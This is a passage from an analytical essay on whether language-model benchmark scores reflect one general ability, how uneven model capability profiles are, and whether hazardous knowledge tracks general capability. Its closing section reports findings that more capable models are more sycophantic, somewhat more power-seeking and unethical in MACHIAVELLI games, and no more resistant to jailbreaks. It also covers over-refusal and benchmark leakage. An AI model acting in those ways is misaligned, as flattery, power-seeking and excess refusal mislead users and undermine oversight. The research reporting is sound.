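The first 20 points of capability raise the easy benchmark's score by 46 points and the hard one's by 22, while the next 20 raise the easy score by 22 and the hard one by 46. Principal component analysis fits straight-line relationships, so one component can't fully capture this pattern. Two easy benchmarks would have similar residuals, as would two hard ones, even though the same ability produced all the scores.

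With the time trend removed, scores on GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at 0.47, so models that were unusually good at school mathematics for their release date also tended to be unusually good at graduate-level science. We would expect a negative correlation if gains on GSM8K usually came with losses on GPQA Diamond.

Krakauer argues that the trade-offs are real because four of the six pairs in the four-benchmark set had negative correlations in both the second and third periods. But with four benchmarks, the average correlation must be near −0.33, so most pairs are likely to be negative in any period. In the five-benchmark set, the correlation between the MATH and GPQA Diamond residuals fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the same two periods. Each period had seven models, so even a change this large could easily be noise. Using parallel analysis, Krakauer found no significant second component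 in any of the seven cases he could test.

### One ability, many small skills, or skills that help each other

The correlations that remain after removing the time trend must be explained by something else that differs between models. Krakauer suggests that the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, might be a common mechanism. But if every model has the same design, the design can't explain why one model is better than another unless some models make better use of it.

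The simplest explanation is that models differ in one underlying ability. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) explains that cheap thermometers give correlated readings because temperature causes all of them. An economic index also summarises many measurements, but it doesn't cause them. If the general score reflects a common cause, as thermometer readings do, improving the underlying ability should improve every skill that depends on it, including skills no developer has worked on.

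In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that researchers don't need to assume a general ability. They define a model's generality by its performance across a range of tasks, and imagine an engineer who builds a robot to play handball, badminton and polo without supposing that it has any "athletic intelligence". This shows that someone can measure or pursue broad competence without knowing what causes it, but it doesn't rule out a common cause.

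Thomson's sampling theory explains the correlations without a general ability. It supposes that each test draws on many small skills, called bonds, and that any two tests share some of them. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes a version in which every bond is equally likely to play a part in a test. Suppose there are 1,000 independent and equally important bonds, and each test uses 600 of them at random. Two tests will share about 360 bonds, so they will correlate at 360/600, or 0.6.

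If one test uses a share p of the bonds and another uses q, their expected correlation is √p × √q. A single factor with loadings √p and √q would produce the same pattern, so the four-test check described earlier couldn't distinguish the two explanations. But they predict different effects of training. Under sampling theory, strengthening a few bonds should help only the tests that use them. For example, answering a question about medicine and fixing a program might both require keeping track of several conditions. Practice at that would help with both, while learning the names of drugs would help only with the medical question.

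Critics of sampling theory point out that, in people, some very narrow tests correlate strongly with *g*, while repeating digits forwards and backwards often correlate only modestly, although the two tasks seem closely related. Van der Maas and colleagues aren't sure these findings are robust. For language models, it's even harder to judge which tasks should overlap, because nobody has a full list of the bonds.

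A third explanation, mutualism, is that skills help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can learn more from explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of more words. Van der Maas and colleagues describe this with an equation that biologists use for populations of animals:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of skill i, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone. The sum covers all the other skills, and Mᵢⱼ measures how much skill j helps skill i. The first term makes growth slow down near the limit, and the second lets other skills push it further. When growth stops, the equation simplifies to:

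xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Skills can correlate strongly even if each one only slightly improves the others. Suppose each system has ten skills whose limits vary independently and equally across systems, and each point of one skill adds 0.08 points to each of the others. When growth stops, any two skills correlate at 0.58. Van der Maas and colleagues show that such a network, with equal interactions, implies exactly the same covariances as a one-factor model with equal loadings, so factor analysis of the final skill levels could not distinguish between them.

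Testing the same people more than once can help distinguish mutualism, in which skills strengthen each other, from a general factor, *g*. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted the results better than a model based on *g*. The study was observational, so some other advantage could have helped with both skills.

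Language models offer a cleaner way to study this because researchers can train them on one thing and test them on another. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025), all the additional training was in English, but gains on MMLU tests in English, Chinese and Japanese correlated strongly. The gain on a test was almost unrelated to how closely the training data resembled it (a correlation of 0.112, which could be due to chance). This suggests that what a model learns in one setting can help in others, though the three sets of tests measure similar knowledge, and the measure of how closely the training data resembled each test was crude. Training doesn't always help in other areas, since training CodeLlama on code made it worse at two other tests. This result doesn't refute mutualism, which allows some skills to interfere with each other.

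### Shared data and shared targets

The correlations could also come from how developers build models. Most developers train on overlapping collections of web text, which cover subjects from law to programming. A model trained with more compute or a better selection of text will probably improve on most of these subjects. Skills that the text barely covers might not improve.

Developers can also choose training text to match the tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a small program to recognise the top 10%, and uses that program to filter the entire collection. A filter based on examples from many benchmarks could raise many scores together, even for skills that have little in common.

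A general factor could appear even if training in one subject never helped with another. Developers might do separate work for every benchmark, because customers want models that can do many things. A company with enough money can pay for mathematics problems, programming exercises and medical questions, so the companies that spend the most would have the best scores on everything.

### "Deep" or "contingent"

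Burnham calls these extremes "deep" and "contingent" in Epoch AI's analysis of the Claude component. In a deep world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and a developer can only raise or lower that ability. Early language models fit this picture because they learned to predict web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks. In a contingent world, every ability requires completely separate work, and scores rise together because developers do all of it. AlphaGo fits this second picture, since it played go better than any human and could do nothing else.

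Sampling theory and mutualism fall in between. Under both, work on one skill can help with others, but no single ability controls them all.

Burnham thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence for the contingent view than the Claude component is. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a company might buy exercises for one industry and find that they improve the model in every field.

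It is hard to explain why benchmark scores rise together entirely by one general ability or entirely by separate work on each task. CodeLlama's uneven results mean that a developer can do more than raise or lower one ability. But Ruan and colleagues could predict from ordinary benchmarks how well models would unscramble words or answer questions in Persian. Developers seem unlikely to have worked on each of those tasks separately and in proportion to everything else.

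Burnham proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data, then checking whether scores on it correlate with the general score. A strong correlation would favour the deep view. He cautions that outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual. He adds that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention, so the unusual tests that people hear about may not be typical.

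*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that benchmark questions have leaked into the text used to train base models. In one case, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated four vocal ranges that a music task's hidden test checks but the task's instructions never mention. The paper also describes MaxxBench, which makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of familiar programming tasks. Models that had done well on the original tasks did much worse on the changed ones.

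A model prepared for many benchmarks can appear generally capable until it is tested on a new one. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers trained small, older models on nine benchmark tasks and tested them on a tenth. T5, a Google model from 2019, did well on the nine and much worse on the tenth. This is close to a small-scale version of a contingent world, although today's models generalise far better than T5.

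Unequal preparation can also hide a common ability. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares models on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA. The models initially ranked differently on the two tests. The rankings agreed much more closely after every model had the same practice on each benchmark, which consisted of one example and then reinforcement learning on the remaining questions. Some of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore comes from familiarity with the format. Because both tests are about mathematics, the result can't show whether mathematics and biology depend on the same ability.

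### Unusual games as a test

Games that developers are unlikely to have trained on come closest to what Burnham had in mind. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested models on Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The models received the rulebook, a card database and a map, and played up to 30 times. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so scores on this game rose somewhat with general capability. But the estimates are noisy, and Epoch AI thinks the intermediate GPT-5.2 may have been as good as GPT-5.5.

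The newer models were still far from expert level. Players lose cards through "fatigue", and a day in the game ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and a player choosing moves at random loses about 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. Neither model improved with practice. Epoch AI interprets this as evidence that models remain fairly limited by what their training covered, and thinks that training on such games would probably help.

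That interpretation favours the contingent view, but Burnham asked whether the models with the highest general scores also do best on an unusual test, and they might do so even if all of them play badly. Epoch AI also looked for a game on which models would start out weak, which is the kind of selection Burnham warned about. A fairer test would use several unfamiliar games, chosen before anyone knew how well models played them, and compare many models of about the same age.

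Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 newly generated positions that appear in no other source. The best model solved less than 40% of them when the benchmark came out in December 2025. Five human players, each given a sample of 20, solved between 40% and 75%. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks*, an informal analysis on LessWrong, grouped chess puzzles with tests of agentic work. Its author guesses that both require reasoning over several steps, which would fit sampling theory well. But the new positions don't test a new skill, since the rules of chess and records of countless games are all over the web.

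Secrecy solves part of this problem. Epoch AI based *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) on a variant of a well-known game and won't say which game, so that developers can't prepare for it. ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a player can complete an unfamiliar game at the first attempt, has similar protection. According to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, only trusted partners can test models on one set of 55 games, and a private set never leaves the organisers' servers. This keeps those games out of training data, but developers can still train on similar ones.

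There may be no sharp line between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, shash42 argues that models often handle new requests well when the requests combine things the models have already seen. A new card game, for example, combines reading, arithmetic and planning. If the best general models also play it best, that could be because they have one powerful ability or because they have more of the small skills the game requires. Burnham's test can therefore provide evidence against a purely contingent world without showing that the common dimension is a single ability.

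A training experiment would be more informative than another table of scores. Researchers could take many copies of one model, train each on a different skill, and test all of them on everything at regular intervals. If one ability underlies all the scores, training that improves it should raise scores even on tests that have little in common with the training. If sampling theory is right, scores should rise only on tests that use the same small skills as the training. If mutualism is right, the trained skill should improve first and the others should follow as they continue to grow. If the correlation is contingent, the other skills should stay where they were.

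## How uneven capability profiles remain

A model's capability profile is its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across skills. Researchers call an uneven profile "jagged", but they use the word for two different comparisons. A model is jagged relative to other models if it does better on some skills, and worse on others, than its general score predicts. It is jagged relative to humans if it is far ahead of people on some tasks and far behind them on others. A strong general factor limits jaggedness relative to other models but not relative to humans.

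### Weaknesses that all models share

Suppose models A to D from the invented table also take a memory test. They score 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%, while an ordinary adult scores 95%. Their mathematics scores were 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, so mathematics and memory correlate at exactly 1. Adding the memory test would raise the first component's share of the variance from 85% to 88%, even though all four models score far below the adult on memory. Correlations depend only on how far each model is from the models' own average, so the human score does not affect them.

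If all four models had scored 0%, the memory column would have no variance, so a researcher couldn't calculate its correlations and would have to leave it out. The ADeLe Team, which developed an alternative evaluation method, makes this criticism of factor analysis in general. When most models of a generation have an ability, or most lack it, the ability explains no variance and can't appear as a factor.

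Language models can have only one to three underlying capabilities and still have jagged profiles, because one factor can account for most of the differences between models while every model has the same gaps compared with people. The team also thinks these two beliefs are inconsistent, although this explanation follows from its own criticism.

It is easy to confuse the two comparisons. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes broad knowledge and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, as "orthogonal" challenges. Its evidence is that models scored above 90% on many MMLU subjects but below 20% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. In statistics, orthogonal means uncorrelated, and a high average on one test and a low average on another can't establish that. The models with the most knowledge might also have solved the most puzzles. (Leading models have since passed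 20%.)

### How much the general score leaves open

For jaggedness relative to other models, a correlation does set a limit, and a short derivation gives its size. Let x be a model's standardised score on a benchmark, g its standardised general score, and r the correlation between them. The best straight-line prediction of x is rg, so the residual is x − rg. Both scores have a variance of 1, which gives:

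variance of residual = 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r²

standard deviation of residual = √(1 − r²)

The typical residual is the square root of the share of variance that the general score leaves unexplained, so it shrinks slowly as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.90, the general score accounts for 81% of the variance, but the typical residual is still 0.44 standard deviations.

The table below shows what this means for a benchmark whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, assuming normally distributed scores. In Epoch AI's data, the median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. Between a benchmark and the ECI, the median was 0.90 and the lowest was 0.46. These are rank correlations, so the table's values are approximate.

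| Correlation | Residual standard deviation | Average gap between two models with equal general scores | Chance that the model with the higher general score does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 23 points | 50% |
| 0.46 | 0.89 | 20 points | 35% |
| 0.73 | 0.68 | 15 points | 24% |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 10 points | 14% |

Two models picked at random would differ by 23 points on average. If their general scores are equal and the correlation is 0.73, they would still differ by an average of 15 points, about a third less. Some of the remaining gap is measurement error, but much of it could be a real difference in skill.

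The general score is even less useful for choosing between leading models, because their general scores are close together. Suppose a benchmark correlates with the general score at 0.90 across all models, and the standard deviation of general scores within a smaller group is a third as large. If the residuals stay the same size in points, the correlation within that group falls to 0.57.

Even two models with the same average score on the same test can fail on quite different tasks. Dhar and colleagues give the example of one system that fails only on trivial tasks and another that fails only on the hardest ones.

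### Four axes instead of one

Human results are a problem for any index with a single dimension, because a single scale can't put people above models on one test and below them on another. Ordinary people solve nearly all the puzzles in VPCT, which asks where a falling ball will land, but skilled people working outside their own field score 22% on GPQA Diamond, a little below chance. Many models show the opposite pattern, and the best scores about 95% on GPQA Diamond.

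The researchers behind the independent Bayesian version of the ECI therefore extended it in 2026 from one ability to four:

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

Each θ is one of a model's abilities, and each a is a positive loading that determines how much that ability counts on the benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is d, and the score from guessing is c, such as 0.25 with four options. Because the formula adds the abilities, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the computation did not converge.

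The data are very sparse. Only 6% of the table is filled, and a typical test-taker has about six scores. At first, repeated runs produced different axes. The researchers got a consistent set by adding two assumptions: that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and that a new release in a series is probably better than the one before. They then named each axis after the benchmarks most closely aligned with it:

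| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because no leading model has taken these tests |

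Four axes predict held-out scores much better than one. The researchers summed the log probability density that each version gave to those scores. The four-axis version beat the one-axis version by about 1,000 (standard error 33) and a three-axis version by 191 (standard error 14). Only about 50 of the scores come from people, so most of the improvement over one axis probably reflects differences between models. The result is compatible with a strong general factor, since all four abilities could rise together while individual models are somewhat better at one than another.

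The comparison with people is less certain. Four of the ten final runs found the same axes but placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models are still below the average person in fluid intelligence and close to overtaking every human group in agentic work. In all the runs, human experts are ahead of the best models in fluid intelligence, but how far ahead depends on a handful of human scores.

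Every model on the scientific axis since 2023 scores above the human groups, but nobody would call the 2023 models better scientists than people with doctorates. The researchers think these benchmarks mainly reward recall across a whole field, where models have the greatest advantage.

### Rating what each task demands

The four axes still come from correlations, so they depend on which models and tests are in the table. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead rate every question on 18 scales before looking at any model's answers. Their method, ADeLe, has eleven scales for cognitive skills such as attention and logical reasoning, five for areas of knowledge, and two that measure how unusual the task is and how long a person would need for it.

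Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to "5 or above". For example, in a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people also rated, its ratings correlated with their agreed ratings at 0.86 on average.

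To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues use only the questions rated at least as demanding of that ability as of any other. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand, fit a logistic curve, and find the level at which the model would answer half the questions correctly. For Llama-3.1-405B, this level was 4.3 in natural science, and the model answered 62% of the questions in that analysis correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would have lowered that percentage to below 40% but left the ability estimate at 4.3.

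ADeLe's estimate for a model uses no other model's results, so it can detect a weakness that every model shares. However, Zhou and colleagues profiled only language models, so their results don't show how much these profiles differ from human ones.

The 15 models tested, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1, differed systematically. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models, even those with only 7 billion parameters, were clearly better at logic and mathematics, at picking out relevant information, and at understanding other minds, though the last result rests on about 300 questions. Making a model larger and training it to reason can therefore produce different capability profiles, a difference that an overall score would hide.

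Zhou and colleagues also trained a separate program for each model to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer correctly. On the measure Hardy and colleagues used, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, these programs averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new tasks. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure may be the same measure rather than accuracy, since the program for GPT-4o scored 0.88 on familiar tasks.

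Good predictions don't prove that models have 18 separate abilities. The ratings could predict success even if models had a single ability, because they contain a lot of information about difficulty and models would still fail harder questions more often. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted success almost as well as the full set. They also argue that the scales are distinct because the ratings correlate only moderately across questions. Those correlations show that tasks can require one skill without another, but not whether models with more of one skill also have more of the other. Fifteen models from three groups are too few to settle that.

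ADeLe raises a serious doubt about earlier correlations. For example, a civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also requires considerable knowledge and several other skills. If many benchmarks mix skills this way, they will correlate partly because they test some of the same skills, as Thomson's sampling theory predicts. Correlations between benchmarks would then overstate how closely the skills themselves are related. The ADeLe Team adds that the benchmark collections used in factor analyses cover too few skills, whereas psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human ability.

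### A profile based on human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, borrow from those decades of work. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To test for it, they use Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from factor analyses of many tests. They divide ability into ten areas worth 10 points each:

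| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

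The total more than doubled, but the profile became slightly more uneven, as the standard deviation across the ten areas rose from 2.7 to 3.1 points. GPT-5 gained no points in memory storage, accurate memory retrieval, or speed. The table also understates how uneven GPT-5 is, because each area's score is capped at 10. A model that far exceeds an educated adult in mathematics gets the same 10 points as one that only matches the adult.

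Ilić and Gignac found that human categories were a poor fit to the correlations between models' scores. That is less of a problem here, because Hendrycks and colleagues use the categories to compare models with people and make no claim about how skills vary between models. However, the scores are less exact than they look, because people judge by hand whether a model can do each task, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that others might reach different totals. Their website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the profile may not describe the leading models of 2026.

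Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could mislead. A system with 90 points but no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia that makes it much less useful than its total suggests. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes this idea further by penalising uneven scores. It combines several kinds of average, from the ordinary mean, where strengths fully offset weaknesses, to stricter ones where they hardly do. This lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to about 24%. On a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, GPT-5 would get zero because it scored zero for storing memories.

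The right penalty for a weakness depends on the task. A model that can't remember yesterday's conversation may write an excellent program but would struggle to manage a month-long project. Developers can also work around a weakness, for example by giving a model a very long text to consult in place of a memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality. But a successful workaround still extends what the system can do, even if the underlying ability hasn't improved.

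Human profiles are uneven too, which makes "human level" an ambiguous standard. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a sample of people on ten mental faculties. A system could score above the human median on all ten, but only one person in 11 would do so if the faculties correlate at 0.50, the upper end of the usual range for human tests. This follows if each score is the sum of a shared part, g, and a specific part, e, with equal variances. All ten scores are above the median when every e is greater than −g. In that case −g is the smallest of 11 independent draws from the same distribution, which has a probability of 1/11.

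### Do the gaps last?

A gap between models and people might last, or models might simply reach human level later on some skills than on others. The gap narrowed greatly within six months on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games that people can solve in full. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score from a leading model was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In July, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported 30.16% for a newer model in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, it reported 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

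The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and is the figure to compare with the earlier ones. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The 37-point difference suggests that much of the remaining gap came from how the system handled information during a game, which developers can change without training a new model.

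ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months, which seems too fast to come only from a general rise in ability. On Epoch AI's logistic curve, with the slope it gives for the original ARC-AGI, that increase would take about 28 points of capability. The 20-point rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 took over a year. This comparison is rough because ARC-AGI-3 may have a steeper slope and a score near zero is a poor measure of capability. But the fast increase is what we would expect if developers had also worked on this kind of task.

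ARC-AGI-3 is an unusual test, however. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its designers wanted it to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so they intended a large initial gap. The same approach produced ARC-AGI-1, which remained a serious challenge from 2019 to 2024, and ARC-AGI-2, which followed in 2025. Each time models catch up, the designers look for something else that people do better. As long as they can find it, some test will show a large gap, even if models are becoming less uneven overall.

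GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning about new problems and for processing sound, while GPT-5, two years later, scored 7 and 6. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Memory may have lagged because more training and better reasoning methods improved the other two skills, but a model whose parameters stay fixed after training cannot store new experiences in them. A gap caused by a model's design could last through many generations and then close soon after someone changes the design.

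The four-axis index suggests that the gap in fluid intelligence is closing more gradually. If the recent trend continues, the best models will match domain experts in spring 2027 and the best human performers by mid-2028, though these dates shift by months or years in the runs that place people differently. Extrapolating the trend would also miss a sudden improvement like the one on ARC-AGI-3, or a skill that stops improving.

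Researchers would get better evidence by giving the same broad set of tests to people and to each new generation of models. If they chose the tests in advance and kept them secret, they could measure how long each gap between people and models lasts, including on skills that attract no prize and little publicity.

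## Whether dangerous capabilities follow the general score

A model with a high general score may still lack a particular dangerous skill. GPT-5 is excellent at mathematics but can't store long-term memories, and another model might be excellent at most things but know little about pathogens or be bad at breaking into networks. Researchers can look for such gaps by testing models on dangerous knowledge and skills and comparing the results with their general scores. The outcome depends heavily on whether the test measures capability or propensity.

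### Hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Its designers meant it as an indirect measure of hazardous knowledge. Ren and colleagues gave it to the chat models whose general scores they had calculated, and found strong rank correlations:

| Field | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training compute |
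|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

Ren and colleagues report all six figures as negative because they reverse the WMDP scores so that knowing less counts as safer. The table above uses the opposite sign, so a positive number means that models with higher general scores know more.

WMDP was not one of the 12 benchmarks used to compute the general score, so the method did not guarantee that the two would correlate. WMDP still correlated with the score about as strongly as those 12 benchmarks did. The first component captured 70.8% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks, so their average squared loading (correlation with the score) is 0.708, and a typical loading is √0.708, or 0.84. GPQA, which was also outside the 12, correlated with the general score at 0.78. The general score was therefore at least as good a guide to a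 model's knowledge of hazardous biology as to its performance on graduate-level science.

This is probably because the subjects overlap. The general score includes MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams, and MMLU, which covers biology, chemistry and computer security among other subjects. A model that has learned a lot from textbooks and scientific papers will do well on these and probably know many of the answers in WMDP too.

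Some of the correlation might come from the format of the tests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how 48 benchmarks ranked 53 models, after discarding eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. Sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). WMDP is multiple-choice, as are many of the benchmarks behind the general score. But the format effect came mainly from tests graded by another language model. Multiple-choice tests were not clearly distinct from tests that require an exact short answer, so format probably explains only a small part of WMDP's correlation with the general score.

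The correlations with compute suggest that training a general-purpose model with more compute usually gives it more hazardous knowledge, even if the developer doesn't aim for that. These correlations are based on only 21 chat models, all from 2024 or earlier. Even for the full set of 26 models, a correlation of 0.86 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.71 to 0.94.

### What the correlation means for one model

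The residual formula can be used to estimate how likely a model with a given general score is to reach a given hazardous-knowledge score. Suppose both scores are standardised and jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.86. A model two standard deviations above average in general score should then be 0.86 × 2, or 1.72, standard deviations above average in hazardous knowledge. Individual models vary around this prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.86²), or 0.51.

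To be less than one standard deviation above average in hazardous knowledge, the model would have to fall short of its prediction by more than 0.72. That is 1.41 times the typical residual, which happens about 8% of the time. The other 92% of such models are more than one standard deviation above average. The same calculation works for other general scores:

| General score (standard deviations from average) | Expected hazardous knowledge | Chance of being more than 1 above average |
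|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.86 | 0.01% |
| 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 0.86 | 39% |
| 2 | 1.72 | 92% |

Nobody has shown that the scores are normally distributed, and 26 models are too few to check the extremes, where the assumption matters most. The formula also requires an ordinary correlation, but 0.86 is a rank correlation. If the scores were exactly normal, it would correspond to an ordinary correlation of 0.87. Using 0.87 would change 92% to 93% and 2.5% to 2.1%, so the type of correlation matters much less than the assumption about the distribution.

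For safety, a developer would want a model two standard deviations above average in general score and no better than average in hazardous knowledge. Its hazardous-knowledge score would have to be 1.72 standard deviations below the prediction, or 3.4 typical residuals. Under the same assumptions, this would happen by accident in about one in 2,700 models built in the usual way with that general score. The calculation doesn't measure how hard it would be to build such a model on purpose, by removing the knowledge or never teaching it.

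The correlation between general scores and hazardous-knowledge scores would be much weaker among leading models because their general scores are close together, as it would for any other benchmark. A regulator could use the general score to decide which models need testing for hazardous knowledge, but would have to run the test to compare two leading models.

### Flattery, harmful conduct and jailbreaks

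Propensities show a different pattern. Ren and colleagues found that sycophancy, the tendency to repeat whatever answer the user seems to prefer, got worse as general scores rose. The correlation was 0.67 for chat models and 0.66 for base models. Larger and better models were apparently more inclined to agree with people even before developers trained them to be helpful.

MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based adventure games, measures how a model behaves when it can gain by seeking power or harming others. More capable models behaved somewhat worse, with correlations of 0.46 for power-seeking and 0.53 for ethical violations. Ren and colleagues describe these correlations as low, although both exceed their own threshold of 0.40 for a low correlation. They also note that scores on these games differed little between models, so even a reliable correlation would mean only a small change in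 behaviour.

Scores on ETHICS, which asks models to recognise everyday moral considerations, correlated much more strongly with the general score, at 0.82. More capable models were better at identifying wrongdoing, although they were also slightly more likely to engage in it in the games.

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Ren and colleagues tried three kinds, and resistance to all of them fell slightly as general scores rose:

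| Source of the jailbreaks | Correlation of resistance with general score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Another language model that refines its attempts | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| An automated search for effective text | −0.28 | −0.09 |

With 26 models, only the −0.43 is clearly different from zero. In this sample, the models with the most dangerous knowledge were no better protected against attempts to extract it. The results make it unlikely that resistance to jailbreaks rises with general capability nearly as fast as hazardous knowledge does, but they don't establish that better models are easier to jailbreak.

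Resistance to jailbreaks depends on what developers do after pretraining, so they can improve it without a more capable model. The correlations could therefore be quite different for models from 2026. The same is true of sycophancy, since we can't infer from a correlation of 0.67 across older models what would happen if developers trained hard against it.

### Refusal is a separate matter

Many benchmarks described as safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests. Refusing is a tendency rather than a skill, and a model that complies may still give a useless answer. These benchmarks therefore can't show whether dangerous capabilities rise with the general score, though people sometimes cite them as if they could.

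Desai and colleagues compared tests of refusal with tests of over-refusal, which check whether a model wrongly turns down harmless requests. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so models that did better on one kind of test tended to do worse on the other. They then tested whether one ability per model could predict answers on both kinds of test. Giving each model a separate ability for each benchmark improved prediction by 0.062 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The improvement was only 0.012 between tests of ordinary capabilities, which fit a single scale well. A single scale on which higher means "safer" therefore fits refusal badly.

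Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, reached a similar conclusion with 192 models and eight benchmarks. For the 134 models with complete scores, they estimated an ability on each benchmark and analysed the correlations:

| Number of factors | Variance explained | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | RMSEA 0.32, far above the usual limit of 0.08 |
| Two | 69% | CFI 0.88, below the usual 0.95 |
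| Three | 77% | CFI 0.97 |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness and truthfulness correlated at 0.01, so we can infer almost nothing about how truthful a model is from how readily it refuses. Strictness and contextual harm correlated at 0.65. One form of parallel analysis supported three factors and another supported two, and they accept that they can't determine the number of factors from their data.

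The eight benchmarks measure how developers have trained models to respond rather than dangerous skill, and developers make different choices about how cautious a model should be. So although the 47% is much lower than the 70 to 80% that researchers often find for capability benchmarks, it doesn't weaken the case for a general capability factor.

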